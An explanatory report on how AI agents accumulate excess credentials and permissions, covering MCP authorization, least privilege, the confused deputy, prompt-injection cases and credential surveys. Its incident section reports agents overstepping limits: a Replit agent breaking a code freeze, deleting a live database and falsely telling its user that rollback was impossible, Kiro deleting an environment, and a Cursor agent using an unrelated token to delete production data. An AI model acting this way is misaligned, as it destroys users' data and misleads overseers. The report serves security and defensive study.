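# Permission accumulation and over-privileged credentials in AI agents

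## Credentials, permissions and the principle of least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal. To act in a database, a mailbox or a cloud account, it needs a credential, a secret or key that proves to a service that its holder may act. Companies and individuals often give agents credentials that allow far more than the work requires, which makes the agents over-privileged. Many agents become over-privileged gradually through permission accumulation, in which people grant access for one job, then for another, and seldom take any of it back. The subject belongs to access control, a branch of computer security that developed around the shared mainframes of the 1960s and 1970s, and nearly all of its vocabulary is older than language models.

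### One request, from agent to database

Suppose an employee of an online shop asks an agent how many orders went out late last month. The orders database is in production, meaning it is a live system that customers depend on, not a development or staging copy. The program that runs the agent, called the host, has given the language model a list of tools, each with a name and a description. The model writes a short structured text that names one tool and its arguments, and the host turns that text into a request, so the model never accesses the database directly.

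In many products, the request follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call external tools. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, one kind of plug for many devices. The July release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026) report close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. They also include a sample call with fields for the tool name ("search"), the search term ("otters"), and the name and version of the program making the request, but none for the reason behind the search.

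The call goes with a credential to an MCP server, a program between the agent and the database. The client attaches an access token to every request under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the standard that covers permissions. The server must check that the token is valid, unexpired and issued specifically for that server. This part of the standard is optional, and servers that run on the user's machine are supposed to skip it. They take credentials from their environment, which in practice are keys that someone stored there beforehand.

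The MCP server then opens its own connection to the database, usually with a second credential, since the client's token is good only for the MCP server. The database runs the command if the second credential permits it. A query that counts late orders would run, and so would a command to delete the whole orders table, if the model had written one and the credential covered deletion. Both the MCP server and the database check the credential, not the intention behind the command. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the model proposes an action and some other part of the system has to decide whether it may go ahead. If that other part checks only the credential, any action the credential permits will go ahead.

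### Tokens, scopes and accounts

Most of the credentials discussed in this report are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard, defines a bearer token as one that any party possessing it can use in every way that any other possessor can. The holder does not have to prove who they are. An API key, the long fixed string that many services issue to programmers, works the same way. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service receiving such a key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked copy of it. API keys also tend to last until somebody cancels them, whereas an access token can be set to expire (after one hour in Jones and Hardt's example).

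A token's scope is the set of operations and resources for which it is valid, written as a list of short labels such as "files:read" or "files:write". Each issuer defines its own labels, and there is no central registry. If a request exceeds the scope, the service refuses it with the error "insufficient_scope" and may name the scope required. The service enforces this limit regardless of the model's reasoning. But the labels are coarse. A scope that permits sending email typically covers any message to any recipient, because the label doesn't specify the task, recipient or content.

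Credentials attach to accounts, and an agent can reach a service through a user's account or its own. With delegated access, the agent acts on behalf of a user, within that user's permissions. The user signs in and approves the access, and the issuer gives the agent's software a token. When the agent has its own account, its software presents that account's credentials without a user's approval. An account that belongs to a program is called a service account. Service accounts and agents' own identities together make up non-human identities, which are accounts or credentials that belong to software instead of a person.

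An agent with delegated access can never exceed what its user may do, a limit that offers much less protection when the user is a system administrator than when the user is a junior clerk. An agent with its own account has whatever permissions an administrator assigned to that account. Everyone who can instruct the agent can use those permissions through it, including people who could not perform the same operation under their own names. The two arrangements also affect what a service can record. If it receives only the agent's account credentials, it has no record of the person who made the request, and if it receives only the user's token, it may have no record that an agent was involved.

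Real systems mix the two, as the online shop does. The MCP server checks the employee's delegated token, then the database checks the server's own account. If the employee may only read orders but the server's account may also delete them, whether the employee can delete an order through the server depends on how carefully the server applies the employee's limits to its database requests. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, makes the general point that an MCP deployment seldom involves only a user and an application.

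### Effective authority

A list of an agent's tools, or of the accounts in its name, can badly understate what it can do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) offers a more exact measure. It treats a permission as a pair of one operation and one resource, so (read, orders table) and (delete, orders table) are separate permissions. An agent's effective authority at a given moment, E, is the set of all pairs it can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. If N is the set of pairs the present task needs, the over-privilege is E minus N, the pairs in E that the task does not need.

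Their running example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service where programmers keep code in project folders called repositories. The user has asked for a summary of the open issues in one repository. The user can reach 50 repositories and has signed the agent in with an older type of token that covers them all:

- **Needed:** 2 read-only tools on 1 repository, or 2 pairs.
- **Held:** about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, on 50 repositories, or up to 2,000 pairs.
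- **Excess:** everything but the 2, including write access to private code.

The figure of 2,000 is an upper bound, since not every tool applies to every repository. The number of permissions is also a poor measure of risk, because one permission to delete a production database matters more than a thousand permissions to read public web pages.

The word "through" makes the definition hard to apply. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the difficulty in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) by asking whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara is on the file's access list, whether O'Hara can change the list, whether O'Hara can change who may change the list, and so on. With agents, indirect access usually comes through stored secrets. If an agent's only tool is a command line on a developer's laptop, but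 a readable file on that laptop contains an administrator's key to the company's cloud account, the agent's effective authority includes everything the key allows. Parkinson and colleagues concede that the component issuing credentials can measure only the authority it has issued. It can't count keys embedded in tools or tokens that tool servers have kept, and they regard sound accounting for these as an open research question.

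Permission accumulation concerns an AI system's operational access, meaning what its credentials and tools enable it to do. This effective authority is different from formal authority and from the influence a system has when people rely on its advice. A bank gives a model formal authority if it makes a rule that the model's score settles all small loan applications. A model whose role is officially advisory gains influence if the bank's staff come to approve whatever it recommends. Neither arrangement requires the model to hold any credentials. A coding assistant, by contrast, may have no formal say over customer records, and nobody may ever consult it about them, but it can still erase them if a key on its machine permits deletion.

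### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard answer to excess access is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder included among eight design principles half a century ago. It holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first reason was to limit damage from accidents and errors, though they also considered deliberate misuse. They added that having fewer privileged programs reduces unforeseen interactions among them and leaves fewer to audit when questions arise about the misuse of a privilege. Their example was the military rule of "need to know". They presented all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine a design more closely but doesn't prove that the design is bad.

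The companion principle of complete mediation also matters here. It requires a check on every access to every object, and the MCP standard similarly requires a token with each request. Another companion principle, fail-safe defaults, means that no one has access until someone grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that recording who may do what at one moment is relatively easy, and that most of the complexity comes from permissions that have to change while programs are running, particularly when the programs themselves request the change.

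*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a different kind of failure, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates customers' code, was kept in a system directory and recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one customer who had learned the file's name gave it as the destination. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

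In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer's and its own, and had no way to state which one it was using for a given write. No single line of its code was wrong. The name "confused deputy" describes a program with powers of its own that someone without those powers can steer. Checking file names would not have helped much, since some requests to write in that directory were legitimate and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

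Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies one object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. The customer would have to supply one for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them. A modern bearer token resembles a capability in that anyone who holds it can use it. But a token with broad scope does not identify a particular object, so whoever directs the agent can make it use the token on any object within that scope.

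The Tymshare case also shows that least privilege by itself limits the harm a confused program can do but does not remove the confusion. The compiler had permission to write to the whole directory, when it needed to write only to the statistics file. A narrower grant would have protected the billing records but not the statistics. A customer could still have named the statistics file as the destination, and the compiler would still have had permission to overwrite it.

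### Why agents strain both ideas

Least privilege is tedious but feasible for a fixed script, because an engineer can read the code, list the operations it performs and grant only those. An agent is given its job in a sentence, and the operations it needs become clear only as it works. An agent asked to fix a failing build may find an outdated library, an expired certificate or a database fault, each of which requires different access. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "triage these tickets", an instruction that expresses a goal but contains no list of permitted operations that a machine could check. The set of available tools can also change. If an administrator approves an agent for reading calendars and someone later connects a payment tool to it, the agent's authority grows without any change to its code.

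A fixed grant leaves more surplus permissions when an agent handles more kinds of task. If the tasks need the permission sets N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on, the grant has to contain all of them, and everything outside N₁ is surplus during the first task. In the GitHub example, a token restricted to reading one repository would be exactly right for the issue summary but useless for the next request, which needs to write code. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that no single static permission set can achieve least privilege for a general-purpose agent. Their argument does not count against narrow grants for agents with one narrow job, or against grants that change from task to task, which is the idea behind just-in-time access.

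Agents are also more likely than scripts to use permissions they don't need. A script does the same thing on every run, so its excess access goes unused unless someone changes the script or steals the key. An agent looking for a way to finish a task may use any permission it has. This can cause damage without any outsider being involved, as when agents deleted production databases in 2025 and 2026.

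The confused deputy problem changes more fundamentally with AI agents. Tymshare's compiler opened files at identifiable points in its code, and a programmer could in principle mark each point with the authority it was meant to use. A language model has no such points, because it receives the user's request and the text of every document the agent opens as one sequence. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text placed in material an agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

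*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. It argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack on a model, and should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This claim about models does not rule out using Hardy's remedy in the surrounding software. A host can give an agent a reference to one folder instead of a key to the whole mailbox, and no injected text can turn that reference into the key. However, Surapani and colleagues found no framework that applies this discipline from end to end, and in some jobs it cannot remove the risk. An agent that answers customers' email has to read strangers' messages and send replies. Because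 the job requires both permissions, a stranger's text can still affect what the agent sends, even under least privilege.

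## How agents come to hold more access than their work needs

An agent that answers customers' email needs some risky permissions, but many agents also hold access that their work doesn't require. This excess often builds up through small choices about setup, tokens and approvals, each of which made sense to the person making it. It seldom comes from one decision to trust an agent with everything.

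### Access an agent has from the start

The simplest way for an agent to gain excess access is to inherit it. A coding agent on a developer's laptop normally runs under that developer's user account, so it can read any file the developer can. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists the credentials this typically includes: an SSH key for logging in to remote machines, a GitHub token, a profile for a cloud provider's command-line tool, and a token for publishing packages to npm, a large registry of JavaScript code. These credentials were already on the machine, so the agent can use them without anyone having granted it access.

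AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes the same habit among developers who connect agents to its services. The developer chooses the agent's credentials in a configuration file, and often picks a personal administrator account, a role shared by the whole team, or a production role. An administrator's role may allow every operation on the company's stored files, on the assumption that the administrator recognises production data and knows what is safe to delete. The agent gets the role without that judgement, and it can make thousands of calls in seconds.

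GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives a rare count of the credentials on such machines. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, analysed the data stolen by Shai-Hulud 2, a self-spreading program that infected developers' systems in November 2025. The 6,943 infected machines held 33,185 different secrets (keys, passwords and tokens). GitGuardian found more than ten on 44% of them and more than 100 on 5%. However, 59% of the machines were automated build servers, so the figures don't describe a typical laptop.

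Agents also get excess access through defaults. Railway, which hosts applications and databases, offers four levels of access to its API. The broadest, an account token, covers everything in every workspace the user belongs to. Narrower tokens cover one workspace or one project, and an OAuth grant covers only what the user has approved for a particular outside app. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that an agent used an account token to delete a production database at PocketOS, a Railway customer. A suitable narrower type existed, but the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and "the path of least resistance" led to the broadest one.

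Automated setup can produce even broader access. The starter toolkit for AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents, creates roles automatically, which AWS promotes as one-command "Instant Setup". Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the permissions in these roles extended across the customer's whole AWS account. An agent with the default role could read the stored memory of every other agent, start any of them, and download the packaged software of unrelated applications. AWS told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation, but Unit 42 reports no change to the default itself.

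### One token for every task

Some excess access comes from planning ahead. An owner who expects an agent to do many kinds of work has to set its permissions before knowing which task comes next. Allowing for the most demanding task is the safe choice for getting the work done.

In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a GitHub assistant gets excess access from a classic token with the broad "repo" scope. The token carries up to 2,000 permissions, but the assistant needs only two, both read-only, to summarize issues. Up to 800 of the 2,000 allow changes, since the assistant has 16 writing tools for use across 50 repositories.

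GitHub also issues fine-grained tokens, which a user can restrict to particular repositories and operations. The table follows a user who starts with the narrowest possible token, for repository A, and then makes two more requests:

| Request | Access needed | Result with the token made for the previous request |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the open issues in A | Read issues in A | No previous token |
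| Fix the failing build in A | Read and write code in A | GitHub refuses, because the token covers only issues |
| Make the same repair in B | Read and write code in B | GitHub refuses, because the token covers only A |

Each refusal stops the agent until the user creates a new token or widens the old one. After three requests, a user who keeps widening the same token has given it five permissions: reading issues in A, reading and writing code in A, and reading and writing code in B. If the next request is another summary of A's issues, four of the five are surplus. If the agent eventually does all three kinds of work in all 50 repositories, the token will hold 150 permissions, and the summary will still need only one. By then the user will have manually granted much of the access a classic token provides, with many interruptions.

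Employers have also long given people more access than their work needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to the fact that nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task, so companies set them by role. The paper argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, from which software can work out the necessary permissions. Many products still set an agent's permissions by role, though. AWS explains that on AgentCore, one role applies to everything the agent does, and the service's settings cannot narrow it for a single call. A developer who wants narrower access has to write code that requests temporary credentials.

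Another drawback of setting permissions in advance is that they may not fit the context in which the agent later uses them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that Michael and Roesner reached this conclusion after reviewing 21 proposed permission systems and 5 commercial agents. For example, a user who lets an agent send email to confirm a meeting has also let it send email about something else next month.

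### Access that builds up

A user might connect an agent to a work mailbox in January, a web browser in February and a public code repository in March. The user approves each connector separately, but together they let the agent read private messages, read text written by strangers, and publish. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Parkinson and colleagues point out that nobody can detect it by checking one call, because it depends on all the access the agent holds at once. A single broad token can also create the combination. Security researchers reported in 2025 that an instruction planted in a public GitHub repository could lead an agent to publish its user's private code.

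The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of approvals. An agent's tenth connector requires one more approval, but it forms 9 new pairs and 36 new groups of three with the connectors already there. Parkinson and colleagues note that when an agent loses a permission, the information it read using that permission stays in its context. An agent that has read the mailbox can therefore still publish its contents after the user disconnects the mailbox.

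Permissions on existing connections grow in a similar way. AWS observes that developers often add permissions as an agent gains new tools and leave the unused ones in place, so an agent that began with read-only access can end up able to write and delete across several services. A single new permission may also bring others with it. AgentCore's code interpreters, which run programs on an agent's behalf, have their own roles. Unit 42 found that the toolkit's default role allowed an agent to use every interpreter in the account, so an agent with few permissions could act with those of the most privileged interpreter.

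Agents can also gain excess access through skills, which are ready-made packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that prepare an agent for a particular kind of work. In tests of publicly available skills, *SkillScope* (2026) confirmed over-privileged behaviour in 7,033 of 16,743 user tasks, or 42%. Most of it came from the plain-language instructions, so a review of the scripts alone would miss it. The tasks were generated for the study, so the 42% is not an estimate of how often this happens in everyday use.

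Approvals can also last much longer than the situation that prompted them. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, asks the user before running most commands, and the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". This saves a rule to a settings file that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository. In *Claude Code (Part 4)*, a programmer who blogs as haddley gave this answer for a PowerShell command, and Claude Code saved a rule allowing any command that starts with PowerShell's name. PowerShell is a general-purpose command language, so the rule covered almost anything the programmer could have done by typing.

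A rule like this removes the person who would have checked the next command, though it gives the agent no new credential, and it can remain in force long after that person has forgotten about it. Anthropic limits the practice in Claude Code, where approval to edit files expires at the end of the session and the tool offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything that the approval would allow. But even a narrow rule can allow more than its wording suggests. For example, the command "npm test" runs whatever test script the project defines, and a coding agent may be editing that script.

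Agents also come across credentials that nobody meant to give them, as when the agent found Railway's account token in a file on the user's machine. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains why such files are common around agents. In March 2025, MCP added support for OAuth, which lets servers obtain short-lived tokens with limited scope. But some services don't support OAuth, so many MCP tools take a long-term API key from the user instead, and the key often ends up in a configuration file.

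People leave keys in conversations too. About 28% of the leaks that GitGuardian studied began entirely outside code repositories, in workplace tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, often because somebody needed access quickly during an urgent repair. GitGuardian also found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. An agent that can search a company's chat history can do much more than read messages if those messages contain working keys, and the administrator who granted the access may not realize this.

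An agent may split a large job among sub-agents. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent in Claude Code by default receives most of the main agent's tools, including its MCP connections, and works under the same approval settings. A sub-agent that only needs to search files can therefore also have access to a connected mailbox, unless someone restricts its tools. Anthropic supplies some restricted sub-agents, including one that explores code but cannot edit files. But if the main agent is running in a mode that skips approval prompts, its sub-agents skip them too, even if their definitions specify a stricter mode.

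Access can also pass from a sub-agent to its parent. When a background sub-agent asks for permission and the user grants it for the session, Claude Code applies the permission to the whole session, including the main agent. The user may have had only the sub-agent's small task in mind.

Finally, credentials made for a trial tend to stay in use after it ends. Skverer (2025) writes in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* that nearly all the sample servers released with MCP in November 2024 relied on simple, long-lived credentials, such as classic GitHub tokens or a database username and password. The official examples later improved, but by then thousands of developers had followed the original pattern in their own servers.

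GitGuardian has the best evidence on how long such keys survive, although its figures don't separate trial keys from others. Of the leaked secrets it confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. These secrets were in public repositories, where anyone could read them, so their owners had an unusually strong reason to cancel them. For more recent leaks, the share still valid was 66% for 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. If the years are comparable, owners who cancel a leaked key mostly do so within about a year, and a key that survives that long will probably survive for several more years.

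### How common the excess is

Excess access was normal long before AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite two older measurements. In 2022, Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated scripts that build and test code, had more permissions than they needed. In 2023, Microsoft reported that the identities in its analysis of several cloud platforms used only 1% of the permissions they held. The second figure probably overstates the problem somewhat, since an unused permission may still be needed. For example, a company may go years without restoring a backup but still need permission to do so.

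The large surveys of agent tools measure which kinds of credential MCP servers use. Skverer collected the README files, or introductory instructions, of 5,205 open-source MCP servers and had a language model classify them. About 88% of the servers required credentials. Some 53% relied on API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived and rarely replaced, while 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers using API keys, 79% took the key from an environment variable, a setting that programs on the same machine can often read.

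These percentages are approximate. The language model classified 26.4% of the servers as "unknown", and Skverer concedes that the model probably had trouble identifying credential types. About 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real server, so the sample may be smaller than it appears. Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells products for managing credentials. Even if every "unknown" server used OAuth, static keys and tokens would still be more common.

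A newer survey gives a higher figure for OAuth, but it looked at a different connection. In the online shop example, the agent's software presents one credential to the MCP server, and the server presents another to the database. Skverer counted the second kind. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the first kind on 7,973 live servers found through internet search engines for security researchers. Of these, 40.55% required no credential, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used a static token or key.

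Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports worse results from a smaller group of internet-facing servers, where 380 of 414 lacked OAuth. Across a wider pool of 640 servers, it also found 687 tools that offered to run operating-system commands without any authentication. An agent that can reach such a server can use the server's permissions without being given a credential.

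These surveys show that many agent tools depend on credentials with no built-in expiry, so access remains until somebody removes it. They don't measure over-privilege directly, and a static key can grant narrower access than an OAuth token. OAuth doesn't guarantee a secure server either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one.

Many of these credentials also leak. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of commits, or saved code changes, grew by 43% over the same period, so the rate of leaks per commit fell slightly. GitGuardian found 24,008 of the secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Part of the cause is that many popular setup guides include instructions to put API keys directly into these files. GitGuardian also found that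 14% of the secrets in MCP files were PostgreSQL connection strings, which contain what a program needs to log in to a database.

### Why people grant too much and seldom take it back

When an agent lacks a permission it needs, it stops working and reports an error, and the developer adds the permission. Excess permissions cause no errors and do no harm until something goes wrong, so a developer who adjusts permissions only in response to errors will add them but never remove them.

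The interruptions from a narrow token and the damage from a broad one also fall on different people. Suppose a narrow token interrupts a developer for ten minutes each week, while a broad one carries a 1-in-1,000 chance each week of an accident that would take the company 200 hours to repair. The broad token's expected repair time is twelve minutes a week, so the narrow token is better for the company. But the developer notices the ten minutes every week and would wait about 19 years, on average, for the accident. The real probabilities are unknown and surely vary a lot between agents, so the example shows only that a sensible person can keep choosing the broad token even when it is the worse choice overall.

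Removing access is even harder to justify. Cancelling an old key may break a system that nobody remembered was using it, particularly when the account has no clear owner. Whoever cancelled the key will probably be blamed for the failure, but nobody will know if the cancellation prevents an accident. According to GitGuardian, so many leaked secrets still work because teams can't replace them without risking an outage.

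Companies that sell agent platforms have a similar incentive. A new customer is more likely to stay if their first agent works after one command, and the agent is more likely to do so with a role that covers the whole account than with one the customer has to design. Railway's token page and AWS's starter toolkit made the broad option easy, although both companies also offered narrower ones.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found in a user study that participants tended to give agents too much access to their data, but became less willing to grant permissions when the agents made mistakes. Because this caution depends on a visible mistake, the owner of an agent that has worked well for a year has no reason to review its permissions, even if they have grown during that time.

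The arrangement has been tolerable for human staff partly because, as Parkinson and colleagues note, people never use most of their excess permissions. For example, an accountant who could delete the customer database has no reason to try. AWS advises its customers to assume instead that an agent may use any permission they grant it, and to ask how much damage would follow if it did.

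## Production systems damaged by agents without any attacker

Three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, one of them at Amazon, support AWS's advice to assume that an agent may use any permission it holds. In each incident, an agent doing ordinary work deleted live data or infrastructure. No outsider had broken in or planted instructions, and the systems accepted the agent's access as valid.

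Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the incidents. Customers who had lost data first reported two of them in public posts, and anonymous Amazon employees first described the third to the *Financial Times*. The companies that ran the affected systems then gave their own accounts.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a website where people build, run and publish apps, largely by describing what they want to an AI agent. Programmers call this vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, started using Replit in July 2025 to build an app for SaaStr's members. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) recounts the following days from Lemkin's posts. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, after running up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25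 monthly plan.

A day later he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and reports. He had also declared a code freeze, a temporary order to change nothing. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* gives the wording as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* reports eleven warnings in capital letters. During the freeze, the agent ran commands that erased the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,196 companies.

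The agent did this with access it already had. At the time, a Replit app used a single database for both development and live use, and the agent had full access to it because building an app involves creating, changing and deleting tables. Those permissions were reasonable for a test database, but here they also covered the live records. Lemkin had assumed that the development and live databases were separate.

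The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. No database setting enforced it, so the database still accepted the agent's commands. SaaStr concluded that nobody could have enforced a real freeze within Replit's design at the time. Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds.

After the deletion, the agent wrote that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of the data. Both statements were false. Lemkin used the rollback and reported on 19 July that it had worked. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew about AI tools, he would have challenged the agent's statement instead of relying on it.

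The Stack objected that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, and that "production" overstated the status of a quickly built pet project. Replit's introductory documentation also stated that a rollback reverses database changes. These are fair objections to the more dramatic versions of the story, but they don't affect the point about access. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development, and called this unacceptable.

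Within about three days, Masad announced that Replit would give each app separate development and production databases, improve its rollback system, and add a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. Replit also gave the agent access to the company's internal documentation so that it would have accurate information about recovery. Replit first released the database separation in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

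The current arrangement is stricter. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can edit the development database but can only read a copy of the production one. The agent can still affect the production database indirectly, because when the user publishes a new version, Replit applies the agent's changes to the development database's structure, such as deleted tables, to the production database. Replit first flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

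The separation may also give less protection to apps that use an outside database, since Replit doesn't control that database's credentials. Under Replit's previous system, copying an app also copied its database address, so the original, the copy and their published versions all used the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

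### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that AWS makes and uses internally. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a live system, according to four people familiar with the matter cited by the *Financial Times*. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays their account that Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

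The incident affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists the date as approximately 15 December because the reports place it only in the middle of the month.

The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. Kiro did not have its own account with permissions limited to the job.

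Amazon objected strongly to the story. In a public reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, and specifically to a misconfigured role, "not AI as the story claims". The two sides compare as follows:

| Question | *Financial Times*, citing employees | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the interruption? | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool or by hand |
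| What could Kiro do? | Everything the engineer could do | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Who checked the change? | Nobody else had to approve it, though AWS would normally require a second person | Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and users configure which actions it can take |
| How serious was it? | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
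| Was there another incident? | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer, another AWS coding tool | No second event affected AWS |

Amazon's and the employees' accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment or dispute the 13-hour interruption. The employees also described an agent with too much access and too little review. The two sides mainly disagree about which of these facts to call the cause.

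The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, but it doesn't explain why anyone would delete a working environment in order to change it. Although Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done so, an experienced engineer might not have. One senior employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools, but its statements include no error rates for either people or agents.

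Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later wrote in a post that the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". Both statements can be true if something went wrong in an internal system.

Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access and giving staff more training, which is consistent with both explanations. Its review of the incident is internal, so outsiders can't check what problem Kiro was working on, whether an engineer approved the deletion, or how the team restored the service. The case is good evidence that an agent can inherit an engineer's excess permissions, but weaker evidence about how the agent came to use them.

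### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent belonged to Cursor, a popular code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder published a long account of what followed while the data was still missing: Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes these steps:

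1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a credential in the staging environment didn't match what the system expected.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
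4. It sent Railway one request containing the token, the name of the delete operation and the volume's identifier. Railway deleted the volume immediately.

Crane put the time at nine seconds. The volume contained the production database, but the request didn't show this because it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits beginning "3d2c42fb". Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the request carried valid authentication and that Railway's API treated it like any command from a person or a deployment script.

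At first, almost all the data seemed lost. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. PocketOS restored the newest copy Crane could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers were missing from PocketOS's database, but its payment system continued to bill them.

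Crane complained that after more than 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. On Monday 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer, whatever the customer's own settings. The deletion had made the customer's regular backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard. The rental firms lost about three days of normal operation and worked to rebuild records that Railway later recovered. Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did.

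Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", root being the traditional name for an account with unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replied that "the right scope existed". Railway's four levels of access differ both in where they work and in whether they limit operations:

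| Level | Where it works | Limits on operations that Railway describes |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Every workspace the user belongs to | None |
| Workspace token | One workspace | None |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | None |
| OAuth grant | Where the user has allowed it | Detailed permissions that the user approves |

If Railway's list is accurate, Crane was wrong about environments and resources, because PocketOS could have replaced its account token with one limited to a single environment in one project.

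Crane has a better case on operations. The job was to manage domains, and Railway describes no ordinary token that can do that without also being able to delete volumes. Even a project token limited to the production environment would apparently have allowed the deletion, if the domains belonged to that environment. The OAuth grant has finer permissions, but Railway designed it for outside apps that act for a user, so it apparently didn't fit PocketOS's work from Railway's command-line tool.

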